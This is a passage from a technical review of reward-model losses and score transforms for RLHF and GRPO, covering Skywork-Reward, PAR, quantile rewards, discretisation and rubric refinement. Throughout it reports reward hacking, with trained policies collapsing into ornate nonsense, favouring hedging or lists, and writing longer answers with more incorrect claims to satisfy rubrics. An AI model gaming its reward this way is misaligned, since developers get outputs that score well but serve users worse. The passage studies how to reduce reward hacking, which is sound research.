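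### The plain loss in Skywork-Reward

The broadest comparison of these losses favours the plain one. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained a reward model with 27 billion parameters on about 80,000 preference pairs, changing only the loss. They measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Loss | Average | Chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 92.0 |
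| Plain, with margins divided by a constant | 93.7 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| Focal (less weight on easy pairs) | 93.6 | 94.3 | 92.0 |
| InternLM2's ranking loss | 93.4 | 93.9 | 92.0 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Tempered logarithm | 92.9 | 96.4 | 91.8 |
| Margin mean squared error | 92.3 | 90.2 | 93.3 |
| Cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 94.0 |

The first five losses score within 0.5 points of each other. The team later removed about 5,000 training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark, and the plain model's average rose from 93.8 to 94.3. This small change in the data had as large an effect as replacing the hinge loss with the plain one. In the table, "InternLM2's ranking loss" includes only the reduced weight on easy pairs, so the comparison doesn't test the barrier.

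Liu and colleagues were looking for losses that would widen the margin between chosen and rejected answers, and measured only ranking accuracy. Their results are a good reason to keep the plain loss for ranking, but they don't show whether another loss would reduce over-focus.

Cross-entropy did much worse than the rest, probably because it uses an absolute standard. It trains the reward model to give every chosen answer a score above zero and every rejected answer a score below zero:

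$$-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}) - \log\big(1-\sigma(r_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

In a preference pair, both answers may be good or both bad. Cross-entropy then forces the score of the better of two bad answers above zero and the score of the worse of two good answers below zero. Cross-entropy did best on safety, where refusing a harmful request is right whatever the other answer is. Pass/fail labels for videos are also absolute judgements, so cross-entropy's poor result on chat preferences may not carry over to them.

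## Reshaping scores after the reward model is trained

Retraining a reward model takes labelled data and time, and developers who use someone else's model may be unable to retrain it. Developers can instead adjust the model's scores before the policy receives them. Most such methods are order-preserving, meaning that they can shrink or stretch the gap between two scores, or make them equal, but never reverse their order.

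### Clipping

The simplest transform is clipping, which replaces every score above a ceiling with the ceiling. In the earlier group of eight outputs, the four failing outputs score 0 and the four passing outputs, which are equally good, score 3, 3, 3 and 9. A ceiling of 5 cuts the top output's lead over the other passing outputs from 6 points to 2, and a ceiling of 3 removes it. But scores have no natural zero, so the right ceiling can differ from prompt to prompt. If the outputs for another prompt had these same scores plus 5, a ceiling of 3 would give good and bad outputs the same score.

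A ceiling can also move with the scores, but then it may stop limiting them. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested fixed and moving ceilings while training a chatbot with PPO. Lowering a fixed ceiling reduced reward hacking. When they instead clipped scores to within one standard deviation of a running average, the chatbot's win rate against its starting model fell to 0%, probably because the running average rises as the policy finds higher scores, and the ceiling rises with it.

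### The log-sigmoid transform

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives a smoother limit from the goal that the policy should write like the starting model but produce only good outputs. By Bayes' rule, that means multiplying each output's starting probability by the probability that the output is good. Training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the starting probability by $e^{u/\beta}$, where $u$ is the reward. At β = 1, the two factors are equal if $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that the output is good.

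They count an output as good if people would prefer it to a reference output for the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of that preference, so the reward becomes

$$u = \log\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

Far below the reference, $u$ rises almost one point for each point of score. Above the reference, it flattens out and never exceeds zero. Suppose people would prefer one output to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Their scores differ by 2.3 points, so at β = 1 the raw scores multiply the second output's probability by a factor ten times as large as the first's. With the log-sigmoid, the second factor is only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01, times as large as the first.

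The reference score determines where the flattening starts. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used the score that 85% of the starting model's answers fall below, estimated from 64 sampled answers per prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. They then trained a small chatbot with PPO at several strengths of KL penalty. At every distance from the starting model, the transformed scores gave higher win rates than the raw ones, as judged by both a larger reward model and a separate language model.

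The resulting policy produced fewer outputs with very high or very low scores. It also formatted answers as lists less often and was less likely to tell users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer, both habits that the reward model favoured. This fits the idea that a few high scores had been rewarding superficial features. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the one used to train the policy, so the two may share some flaws.

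The transform subtracts a reference score and then applies a log-sigmoid, and neither step helped alone. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid leaves the best policy unchanged, because it shifts the scores of all outputs for a prompt by the same amount. Applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero made results worse, since a score of zero may be high for one prompt and low for another.

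The transform also changes the result when developers add several rewards together. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. The sums of their raw scores are equal. Adding the log-sigmoids is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second. An extreme score on one quality can no longer make up for a poor result on another. The transform can therefore change the overall ranking, even though it preserves the order on each quality.

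### Preference As Reward

Fu and colleagues drop the logarithm and use the probability itself, averaged over $M$ reference outputs from the starting model:

$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{(m)}\big).$$

Preference As Reward (PAR) gets its name from its new reward, which is the predicted chance that people would prefer the policy's output to a reference output. With a single reference that scores 2, a score of 3 becomes σ(1) = 0.73 and a score of 9 becomes σ(7) = 0.999, so the 6-point gap between them shrinks to 0.27.

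The table shows the best policy for the group of eight outputs under a KL penalty, with a reference of 2:

| Reward | β | Highest-scoring pass | Each other pass | Each fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 99.2% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Log-sigmoid | 1 | 27.2% | 19.9% | 3.2% |
| PAR | 1 | 20.2% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| PAR | 0.2 | 54.5% | 14.3% | 0.7% |

PAR also shrinks the gap between failing and ordinary passing outputs from 3 points to 0.61. The policy therefore still fails a third of the time at β = 1. A weaker penalty fixes this but restores part of the top output's dominance.

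To test PAR, Fu and colleagues trained a chatbot with 2 billion parameters on about 33,000 prompts. They compared the plain scores with PAR and seven other remedies, and had a language model judge the results against the starting model, whose win rate is 50% by definition. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one pass through the data, and at the checkpoint that did best on a separate test set:

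| Method | After one pass | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scores | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipping around the running average | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Dividing by the running standard deviation | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Penalty on squared scores in reward-model training | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Separate score for length | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Averaging the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
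| Rescaling to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

With the plain scores, the policy collapsed completely. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, it wrote ornate nonsense about "enchanting architectural mosaics". The penalty on squared scores didn't prevent a collapse either.

All the methods did about equally well at their best checkpoints. A win rate of 70% on AlpacaEval's 805 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so most of the differences in that column could be chance. But PAR gave developers more time to stop training before the policy deteriorated. Its win rate held up through a second pass, whereas those of its two closest competitors declined. Fu and colleagues concede that reward hacking still occurs if training lasts long enough.

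According to the abstract, PAR beats competing methods by at least 5 percentage points. In the results after one pass, it leads rescaling by 3.8 points with the length adjustment and 4.4 without it.

The success of rescaling also raises doubts about why PAR works. Rescaling by the lowest and highest scores seen so far leaves the relative spacing of scores unchanged. But it makes every reward smaller, which gives the KL penalty more influence, and it makes rewards easier to predict for the second network that PPO trains. Much of PAR's advantage over plain scores may come from these two effects rather than from how the sigmoid compresses the highest scores.

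### Less to gain under GRPO

GRPO cancels any rescaling that treats all scores in a group alike, so only a change in relative spacing can matter. These are the group advantages for the same eight outputs:

| Reward | Highest-scoring pass | Each other pass | Each fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2.32 | 0.26 | −0.77 |
| Clipped at 5 | 1.75 | 0.67 | −0.94 |
| PAR, reference 2 | 1.55 | 0.78 | −0.97 |
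| Log-sigmoid, reference 2 | 1.24 | 0.91 | −0.99 |

All three transforms reduce over-focus here, but a badly chosen reference can make PAR increase it. Well below the reference, the sigmoid behaves like an exponential and stretches the scores. If the reference scored 9 instead of 2, the ordinary passes would receive 0.002 and the top output 0.5. The top output's advantage would rise to 2.65, close to the maximum for a group of eight. The log-sigmoid is nearly linear there, so it would roughly preserve the spacing.

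In a group with seven scores of 4.00 and one of 4.01, PAR and the log-sigmoid have no effect because they keep the top score slightly ahead.

Fu and colleagues also trained with GRPO and saw no reward hacking even with plain scores. PAR did only slightly better late in training. They credit the absence of PPO's second network, which suggests that this network contributed as much as over-focus to the collapses under PPO. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another explanation, that group normalisation dilutes extreme rewards. It tested an extreme reward for following a template, and at both 2 and 8 billion parameters GRPO was less prone to hacking than RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

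Leaving out the division would let reshaping have more effect, and He and colleagues found that this change helps a little by itself. They trained an image generator to render legible text and measured general image quality with HPSv3, a reward model not used in training. The HPSv3 score fell from 9.70 to 8.11 with standard GRPO and to 8.32 without the division.

### Ranks and quantiles

Developers can also discard the distances between scores and keep only their order. *GOPO* (2026) replaces the scores in each group with ranks, much as Pref-GRPO replaces them with win rates. A chatbot with 4 billion parameters trained this way reached GRPO's final validation reward at step 175, earlier than GRPO did. At that step it won 52% of comparisons with the final GRPO model, so ranking improved training speed more than quality.

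*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) compares each output with the starting model's outputs for the same prompt, instead of with the other outputs sampled alongside it. An output's new reward is its quantile, the share of the starting model's outputs that score no higher. If the eight outputs in the example are typical of the starting model, a fail gets 0.5, an ordinary pass 0.875 and the top pass 1. The top pass's lead over an ordinary pass falls from 6 points to 0.125.

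They chose quantiles mainly to solve a problem with the constant $Z$ in the formula for the best policy. $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's outputs, and a few rare high scores can dominate that average. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores look like, so $Z$ has an exact value:

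$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right).$$

Because $Z$ is known, training is an ordinary regression that fits $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each output to the output's quantile minus $\beta\log Z$. It can use single outputs collected in advance, whereas DPO needs pairs.

The formula also limits over-focus. The best policy multiplies the probability of the highest-scoring output by $e^{1/\beta}/Z$, which is about 1/β. With β = 0.1, no output can become more than about ten times as likely, however high its score, so one that the starting model produces once in a thousand tries could rise to about 1% at most. In the earlier example with raw scores, a 6-point lead raised such an output to 29% at β = 1.

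Quantiles have the opposite weakness. When the starting model's outputs are all equally good, their quantiles still run from 0 to 1, so the transform turns negligible differences into the full range of rewards. A rough estimate of the quantile avoids some of this. If the estimate uses a single reference output, every reward is 0 or 1, depending on whether the output scores at least as high as the reference.

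One reference was enough in some of the experiments. Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods, using the same reward model throughout. The closest comparison is with REBEL, which fits the policy to raw differences between scores. These are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Starting model and data | Quantiles | REBEL | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 50.6% | 46.3% | 47.7% | 49.2% |
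| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8% | 39.5% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 44.4% | 40.7% | 42.1% | 44.0% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% | 38.8% |

The method used one reference per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. It beat REBEL by 3.7 to 10.3 points in all four settings, but REBEL also differs in learning from pairs, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of quantiles. With Mistral, the method was level with or barely ahead of SimPO, a length-corrected variant of DPO. On programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, the quantile method reached 32.7%, against 30.2% for DPO and 26.1% for REBEL.

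### Grouping scores into levels

Unlike these transforms, the discretisation used by Viswanathan and colleagues is meant to identify which outputs are equally good. It replaces the scores with a few whole-number levels. They model each score as quality plus error, so good answers might score between 5 and 15 and bad ones between −5 and 5. A threshold at 5 would then sort every answer correctly and give equally good answers equal rewards. A threshold at 10 would be harmful, because half of all pairs of good answers would get different rewards.

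Since nobody knows the right thresholds in advance, the algorithm estimates them separately for each group of answers:

1. The reward model scores each answer four times, each time with a random 2% of the network switched off, a technique known as dropout. The standard deviation of the four scores, $\hat\sigma_i$, serves as an estimate of the noise.
2. For each pair of answers, the algorithm calculates the probability that their scores really differ by less than a tolerance Δ.
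3. It merges answers into clusters, but only if this probability exceeds a cut-off $p^*$ for every pair in the cluster.
4. It ranks the clusters by average score, and each answer's new reward is the rank of its cluster.

If the noise is normally distributed and the two scores differ by $d$, the probability in the second step is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta-d}{s}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta-d}{s}\right), \qquad s=\sqrt{\hat\sigma_i^2+\hat\sigma_j^2},$$

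where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For Skywork V1, Viswanathan and colleagues set Δ to 10 points and $p^*$ to 0.8, after trying values on 13 handwritten prompts.

We can apply this to the seven Wimbledon answers listed earlier with their Skywork V1 scores. If each score has a noise of 2 points, two answers can share a cluster when their scores differ by less than about 7.6. Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh, who score between −1.3 and −8.2, form the upper level. Cabal and Farah, who also won titles, are on the lower level with Sock and Hingis, who didn't. The algorithm removes the differences among three right answers, but it also ties two right answers with two wrong ones.

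Discretisation cannot fix a reward model whose scores differ more among good outputs than between good and bad ones. In the group of eight, the ordinary passes score 3 points above the fails and 6 points below the top pass. If the noise is the same for all eight, any tolerance wide enough to merge the ordinary passes with the top pass would also merge them with the fails. The best available result is three levels, which lowers the top output's group advantage only from 2.32 to 1.98.

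Discretisation does help with the illusory advantage created by nearly equal scores. The outputs scoring 4.00 and 4.01 would normally share a level, so all eight would have an advantage of zero.

On the Ties questions, clustering raised specificity for all four reward models, but at a cost:

| Reward model | Specificity, raw → clustered | Discriminative ability, raw → clustered | Ties score, raw → clustered |
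|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.2% → 97.4% | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2% → 50.4% | 98.1% → 96.0% | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 41.4% → 78.5% | 97.0% → 82.6% | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 35.4% → 56.0% | 93.3% → 85.4% | 49.4 → 43.7 |

The average of specificity and discriminative ability rose in every case, but the benchmark's own Ties score fell. A reward model fails the accuracy part of that score on a prompt if it ties even one wrong answer with a right one. Skywork V1's accuracy dropped from 99.0% to 74.5%.

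The dropout step may matter less than the tolerance that the researchers set by hand. Dropout measures how unstable the network is, so it would hardly detect a stable preference for an irrelevant feature. Varying the number of dropout samples from 3 to 12 made almost no difference. That check also gives a specificity of only 43.6% for Skywork V1, while the main results report 52.5% for what appears to be the same set-up, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

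### Training on the levels

The evidence that discretised scores produce better policies is stronger than the evidence that they produce better ties, and better policies matter more. Viswanathan and colleagues also ran their hedging experiment with discretised scores. When 20% of the reward model's training pairs favoured hedging, the policy trained on discretised scores hedged far less than the one trained on raw scores, and it kept its ability to follow instructions. It had settled on a sensible answer to the riddle by step 64 and gave the same answer at step 112.

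Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well when 10% of the pairs favoured hedging, but failed badly when 20% did. The researchers suggest that when the unwanted preference is strong, clipping removes the reward for correctness instead of the reward for hedging.

For a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by GRPO on 60,000 prompts. Half came from datasets of school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and precise instructions (IFEval), and the other half were ordinary chatbot requests. Four reward models, two strengths of KL penalty and three benchmarks gave 24 comparisons between raw and discretised scores. Discretised scores did better by more than one standard deviation in ten comparisons, and the other fourteen showed no clear difference.

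The results on MATH show where the gains came from. The chatbot's accuracy before training was 47.2%.

| Reward model | Weak KL penalty, raw → levels | Strong KL penalty, raw → levels |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% → 49.6% | 51.9% → 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% → 47.8% | 51.6% → 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% → 45.9% | 48.5% → 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% → 38.0% | 20.8% → 45.1% |

Discretisation helped most with ArmoRM, where training on raw scores had made the chatbot much worse. With a good reward model, it added at most a point or two, so it seems mainly to protect against a poor one.

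The fall from 51.6% to 33.4% with Skywork V2 isn't significant because the three runs varied so much, with a standard deviation of 28 points. One run collapsed and answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. Discretisation also slowed training from 64 to 56 prompts per minute. The experiments cover one chatbot and one algorithm, on benchmarks where most answers are either right or wrong, so they give little guidance for video.

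### When the ranking itself is wrong

If the reward model scores a worse output above a better one, an order-preserving transform cannot reverse their order. At best it can turn the error into a tie, as clustering did with Farah and Sock in the Wimbledon example; correcting the order requires information beyond the score. A transform that creates no ties has no effect on best-of-N sampling.

One such piece of information is how unfamiliar an output is. The penalty that Yu and colleagues use in best-of-N sampling, which we met earlier, lowers the scores of unfamiliar outputs:

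$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \lambda\,\lVert \hat h - h\rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the reward model's list of internal features for the output and $\hat h$ is a small network's prediction of that list. In one example, the reward model's favourite among 1,000 answers was a long, wrong solution to a problem about laundry. The penalty moved it from 1st place to 996th. In another, it moved a short, correct solution from 976th place to 1st.

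The predictor must be accurate, but not so accurate that it can also predict the features of unfamiliar answers. A larger predictor led to worse choices for this reason, even though it reproduced the features more accurately. The choice of features also matters. When the predictor was trained on the output of a randomly initialised network instead, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 answers peaked at 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features.

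The long solution also ignored the required answer format, so part of the benefit may come from favouring answers in the usual format. But a penalty on novelty could also lower the score of an excellent answer that is unlike what the starting model normally writes.

He and colleagues use disagreement between reward models as the warning sign. They compare each image's win rate within the batch under the reward model used in training with its average win rate under two other reward models. They apply the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images for which the first win rate most exceeds the second. They also update the starting model used for comparison as training proceeds, and give extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

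In the text-rendering task, plain GRPO reached 93% text accuracy and an HPSv3 quality score of 8.11. Applying a KL penalty to every image, without dividing by the standard deviation, raised the quality score to 9.89 but lowered accuracy to 86%. The full method reached 92% accuracy and a quality score of 9.75. Without the extra weight for diversity, it reached 91% and 9.22, so the selective penalty accounts for only part of the improvement. The method needs additional reward models with different flaws, and He and colleagues leave open whether this would be practical for video.

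## Whether differences among the best outputs are noise or signal

Most of the remedies so far weaken or remove the score differences among good outputs. If those differences are noise, the policy loses nothing. But some passing outputs may be better than others, and a policy that already produces mostly good outputs can improve only by learning which are better. Flattening the scores could then remove the information it needs to improve.

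### Ranking errors at the top

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, formalise this objection by asking which reward model errors most harm a policy trained with a KL penalty. In their setup, true quality runs from 0 to 1, and the starting model's outputs are spread evenly over that range. A function $f$ maps each output's true quality to its score. They assume that $f$ only rearranges the outputs, so the scores are spread evenly over the same range.

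Under these assumptions, the KL divergence of the best policy depends on the penalty strength β and not on $f$. The policy's win rate against the starting model is

$$W = \frac{\int_0^1 f^{-1}(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)},$$

where $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true quality of the output that scores $u$. The exponential gives the highest scores nearly all the weight. At β = 0.1, reversing the order of the best 10% of outputs lowers the win rate by 1 percentage point, while reversing the order of the worst 10% lowers it by about 0.0001 points.

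The formula gives these win rates for a perfect ranking and two faulty ones:

| β | KL divergence | Perfect ranking | Best 10% in reverse order | Best 10% in correct order, the rest reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 90.0% | 89.0% | 64.2% |
| 0.04 | 2.2 | 96.0% | 92.5% | 89.3% |
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 98.0% | 91.9% | 97.4% |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 99.0% | 91.0% | 99.0% |

A reward model that ranks only the top 10% of outputs correctly does almost as well as a perfect one at a KL divergence of 2.9, about the same as keeping the best of 50 outputs. If the top 10% are in reverse order, the win rate peaks at about 92.5% and then falls towards 90%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimisation comes mainly from errors among the best outputs.

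The assumption of evenly spread quality is less restrictive than it looks, because we can measure an output's quality by its rank among the starting model's outputs. But this works only if no two outputs are equally good, which is the point in dispute. If the best 10% were all equally good, reversing their order would do no harm.

The theorem also assumes that scores are evenly spread, which rules out ties and outliers, so it covers wrong rankings but not over-focus or its remedies.

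We can still use the same model of quality to estimate how much flattening would lower the win rate. Suppose half of the starting model's outputs pass, and the reward model gives all of them the same score. Training can then at best produce a policy that outputs only passes, chosen at random. Its win rate is 75%, at a KL divergence of 0.69. A perfect ranking would give about 82% at the same divergence, and more with further training.

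In this model, flattening does harm only if the reward model ranks passing outputs better than chance. If it ranked them at random, the win rate without flattening would stay near 75%, but the policy would drift further from its starting model for no benefit. If it ranked them in reverse order, strong optimisation would push the win rate down towards 50%.

### Rubrics that separate great answers

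Zhang and colleagues also tested whether distinguishing better among good answers produces a better policy. Their reward came from a rubric, a list of weighted yes/no criteria, and an answer's score was the weighted share of criteria it met. Rubrics often give two good answers the same score. To break ties, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 two strong answers to a prompt and had it add criteria that distinguished them.

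In one case, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. The new criterion required a mention that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one answer included it. A pass/fail label could easily have hidden this difference.

The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on the resulting scores. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the "diverse" pairs came from a wider set of strong models. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model:

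| Training | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of great answers, no rubric | 35.9% | 25.8% | 0.300 |
| Initial rubrics | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined on one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined on one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined on four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined on four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

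The most useful comparison is between rubrics refined with one good pair and those refined with one great pair, since both had the same amount of refinement. The great pair gave better results on every reported measure. In longer runs on health and finance questions, policies trained with the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly, while those trained with the most refined rubrics maintained their performance much longer.

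GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, so the win rates partly reflect how well the policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench scores are stronger evidence because they use criteria curated by experts. With 1,000 test prompts, a win rate near 35% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the step from 38.7% to 39.7% could be chance, but the overall rise from 31.3% is too large to be chance.

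Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences. For pairs of strong answers, agreement rose from 40.3% with the initial rubrics to 47.9% with the most refined ones. For pairs of weak answers, it rose from 66.2% to 69.8%. Ties counted as errors, so agreement below 50% doesn't mean the rubrics ranked strong answers worse than chance, and some of the gain may have come from breaking ties.

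*RuACT* (2026) separates these two effects. It adds finer criteria to rubrics that no longer distinguish a policy's answers. In a test on 2,400 answers to medical questions, the finer criteria raised the share of pairs with different scores from 65.9% to 88.9%. Agreement with blind quality judgements, counting a tie as half right, rose from 57.7% to 60.8%. If the existing rankings stayed the same, the new criteria correctly ranked roughly 63% of the tied pairs they separated. Shuffled criteria separated even more pairs, 90.4%, but agreement fell to 53.6%.

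So at least some differences among answers that had tied were real, and a reward model could partly detect them. The shuffled criteria show that separating answers does not help by itself.

Finer rubrics can also bring new flaws. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of their total weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% for leaving something out. During training, the policy met more of the inclusion criteria and slightly fewer of the omission criteria, while its answers grew longer and contained more incorrect claims. The requirement to mention urgent imaging is an inclusion criterion, and a policy can meet many such criteria by writing more.

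### Low variance and slow learning

A reward model can rank every output correctly and still provide a poor training signal if its scores are too close together. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Training changes an output's probability according to how far its score lies from the average, so if all the outputs the policy is likely to produce have nearly the same score, their probabilities change little.

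The variance of the scores measures this separation. Razin and colleagues show that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\left(\text{average variance of the scores for a prompt}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. The same limit applies to gains in true quality.

One experiment used a chatbot with 2.8 billion parameters and took ArmoRM as the gold reward. Five ordinary reward models each ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the chatbot's own outputs correctly, with score variances from 0.31 to 0.63. A sixth reward model was the gold reward with its scores squeezed together, so it ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. The chatbot trained on the squeezed scores gained gold reward much more slowly than those trained on less accurate models. In the first couple of passes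 through the data, training on one ordinary reward model raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself.

Across the six reward models, the gain in gold reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the chatbot's outputs. Six models is a small sample, and the researchers had deliberately made one of them both accurate and slow. The advantage also faded with longer training, because the gold reward levelled off sooner under the ordinary reward models and could decline through reward hacking.

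This result is a warning against methods that pull all scores together, such as a strong penalty on squared scores. It applies less directly to GRPO, which cancels any uniform shrinking of the scores, unlike the RLOO algorithm used in the main experiment. For best-of-N sampling, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, no matter how close together its scores are.

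### Too much compression in video reward models

Lian and colleagues found signs of the same danger in their own work. They added a cross-entropy term to the win-tie loss to push the scores of passing samples above zero and those of failing samples below it. The idea came from *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reward models for images and video, where the term had a small weight and helped training converge.

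| Loss | Accuracy | Average margin between pass and fail | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-tie | 78.48% | 3.72 | 0.8999 | 0.3302 |
| Win-tie with cross-entropy | 78.32% | 2.97 | 0.8826 | 0.1154 |
| Cross-entropy alone | 75.99% | 1.75 | – | – |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the margin fell by a fifth and the trained generator did worse on both measures. Lian and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy pushes the scores towards two values, one for passes and one for fails, which hides the small differences in quality that the generator needs to learn from.

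The smaller margin can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO would cancel a one-fifth reduction in every gap between scores. The relative spacing of the scores must have changed too, which the average margin doesn't measure. Motion quality is also the less reliable of the two measures. Human fidelity fell by only 0.017 and stayed above the 0.8693 reached with the plain loss.

The explanation also seems to conflict with the case for ties, since the win-tie loss is meant to bring the scores of passes closer together. Both can be right if the useful differences are among the fails, which the win-tie loss leaves alone, or if the ties only partly even out the passes. The researchers could check this by measuring the spread of scores among passes and among fails separately under each loss.

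Score clustering is a more extreme case of compression. Lian and colleagues trained reward models to judge how well videos match their prompts. Two common architectures, one scoring from the last token and the other from the probability of "yes", gave many videos identical scores, clustered at a few values. On videos from unfamiliar generators, their accuracy was 31.9% and 31.4%, compared with 60.3% for the team's new architecture. Random scores would give about 50%, so many of the errors must have been ties.

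Published models that output ratings or categories did even worse. LiFT, which labels videos as good, normal or bad, ranked 7.4% of these pairs correctly. A generator trained by GRPO would learn nothing from a group of videos that all received the same label.

The "yes" architecture doesn't always cause clustering. It worked well for deformity and physical plausibility with the same underlying model, and with another model, Qwen2-VL, it reached 55.3% on prompt matching without clustering. Developers therefore need to check the score distribution for each reward model and each dimension.

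Wu and colleagues take high score variance late in training as a sign that the generator has resisted reward hacking, since a generator that makes nearly identical images would receive nearly identical scores. This is almost the opposite of how the win-tie loss treats variance. But variance would also be high if the reward model scored equally good images very differently, so high variance alone doesn't show whether the images are varied or the reward model is oversensitive.

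### Variance between levels and within them

Viswanathan and colleagues answer the argument from variance by asking where the variance comes from. They hold that variance between outputs of different quality helps training, while variance among outputs of equal quality harms it. If $r$ is the score and $u$ the quality level, the two parts add up to the total:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid u]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(r\mid u)\big].$$

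In the earlier group of eight outputs, four fails score 0 and four equally good passes score 3, 3, 3 and 9. The variance is 8.44, of which 5.06 lies between passes and fails and 3.38 among the passes. If every pass scored 4.5, the variance would be 5.06, so a developer who simply preferred higher variance would choose the uneven scores, which cause over-focus.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, offer a more precise way to judge which variance is useful. In a small training step, the average amount of any feature $f$ in the policy's outputs changes roughly in proportion to its covariance with the score:

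$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f] \;\propto\; \operatorname{Cov}(f, r),$$

calculated among outputs for the same prompt. The feature could be passing, but it could also be golden light or length.

In the group of eight, the covariance between passing and the score is 1.125 with either set of scores, so the uneven scores don't raise the pass rate any faster, despite their higher variance. Under GRPO's normalisation, the even scores raise it about 29% faster. The extra variance only makes the policy learn whatever distinguishes the output that scored 9.

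To test the formula, Wang and colleagues altered how strongly a reward model rewarded headings, bold text, lists and summaries, then ran reinforcement learning 54 times. Forecasts made before training explained 82% of the changes in headings and bold text, lists and length after 200 steps. Over the first 30 steps, forecasts of how far the policy's reward would rise above a gold reward ranked the altered models well (correlation 0.94), but by step 200 the order of the models had reversed. The policy changes as it trains, so developers would have to recalculate the covariances.

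Two other results support the view that variance alone is a poor guide. When Razin and colleagues tested published reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores but not the largest rise in gold reward, because it was inaccurate. Gui and colleagues tried to predict when best-of-N sampling would benefit from a smaller N. The spread of the top scores had an AUC of 0.36, which is worse than chance (0.5). Ordinary ranking accuracy had an AUC of 0.97, and the true quality of the top-scoring outputs had 0.98. These figures are rough because only nine of the 130 cases would have benefited.

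### When a pass is final

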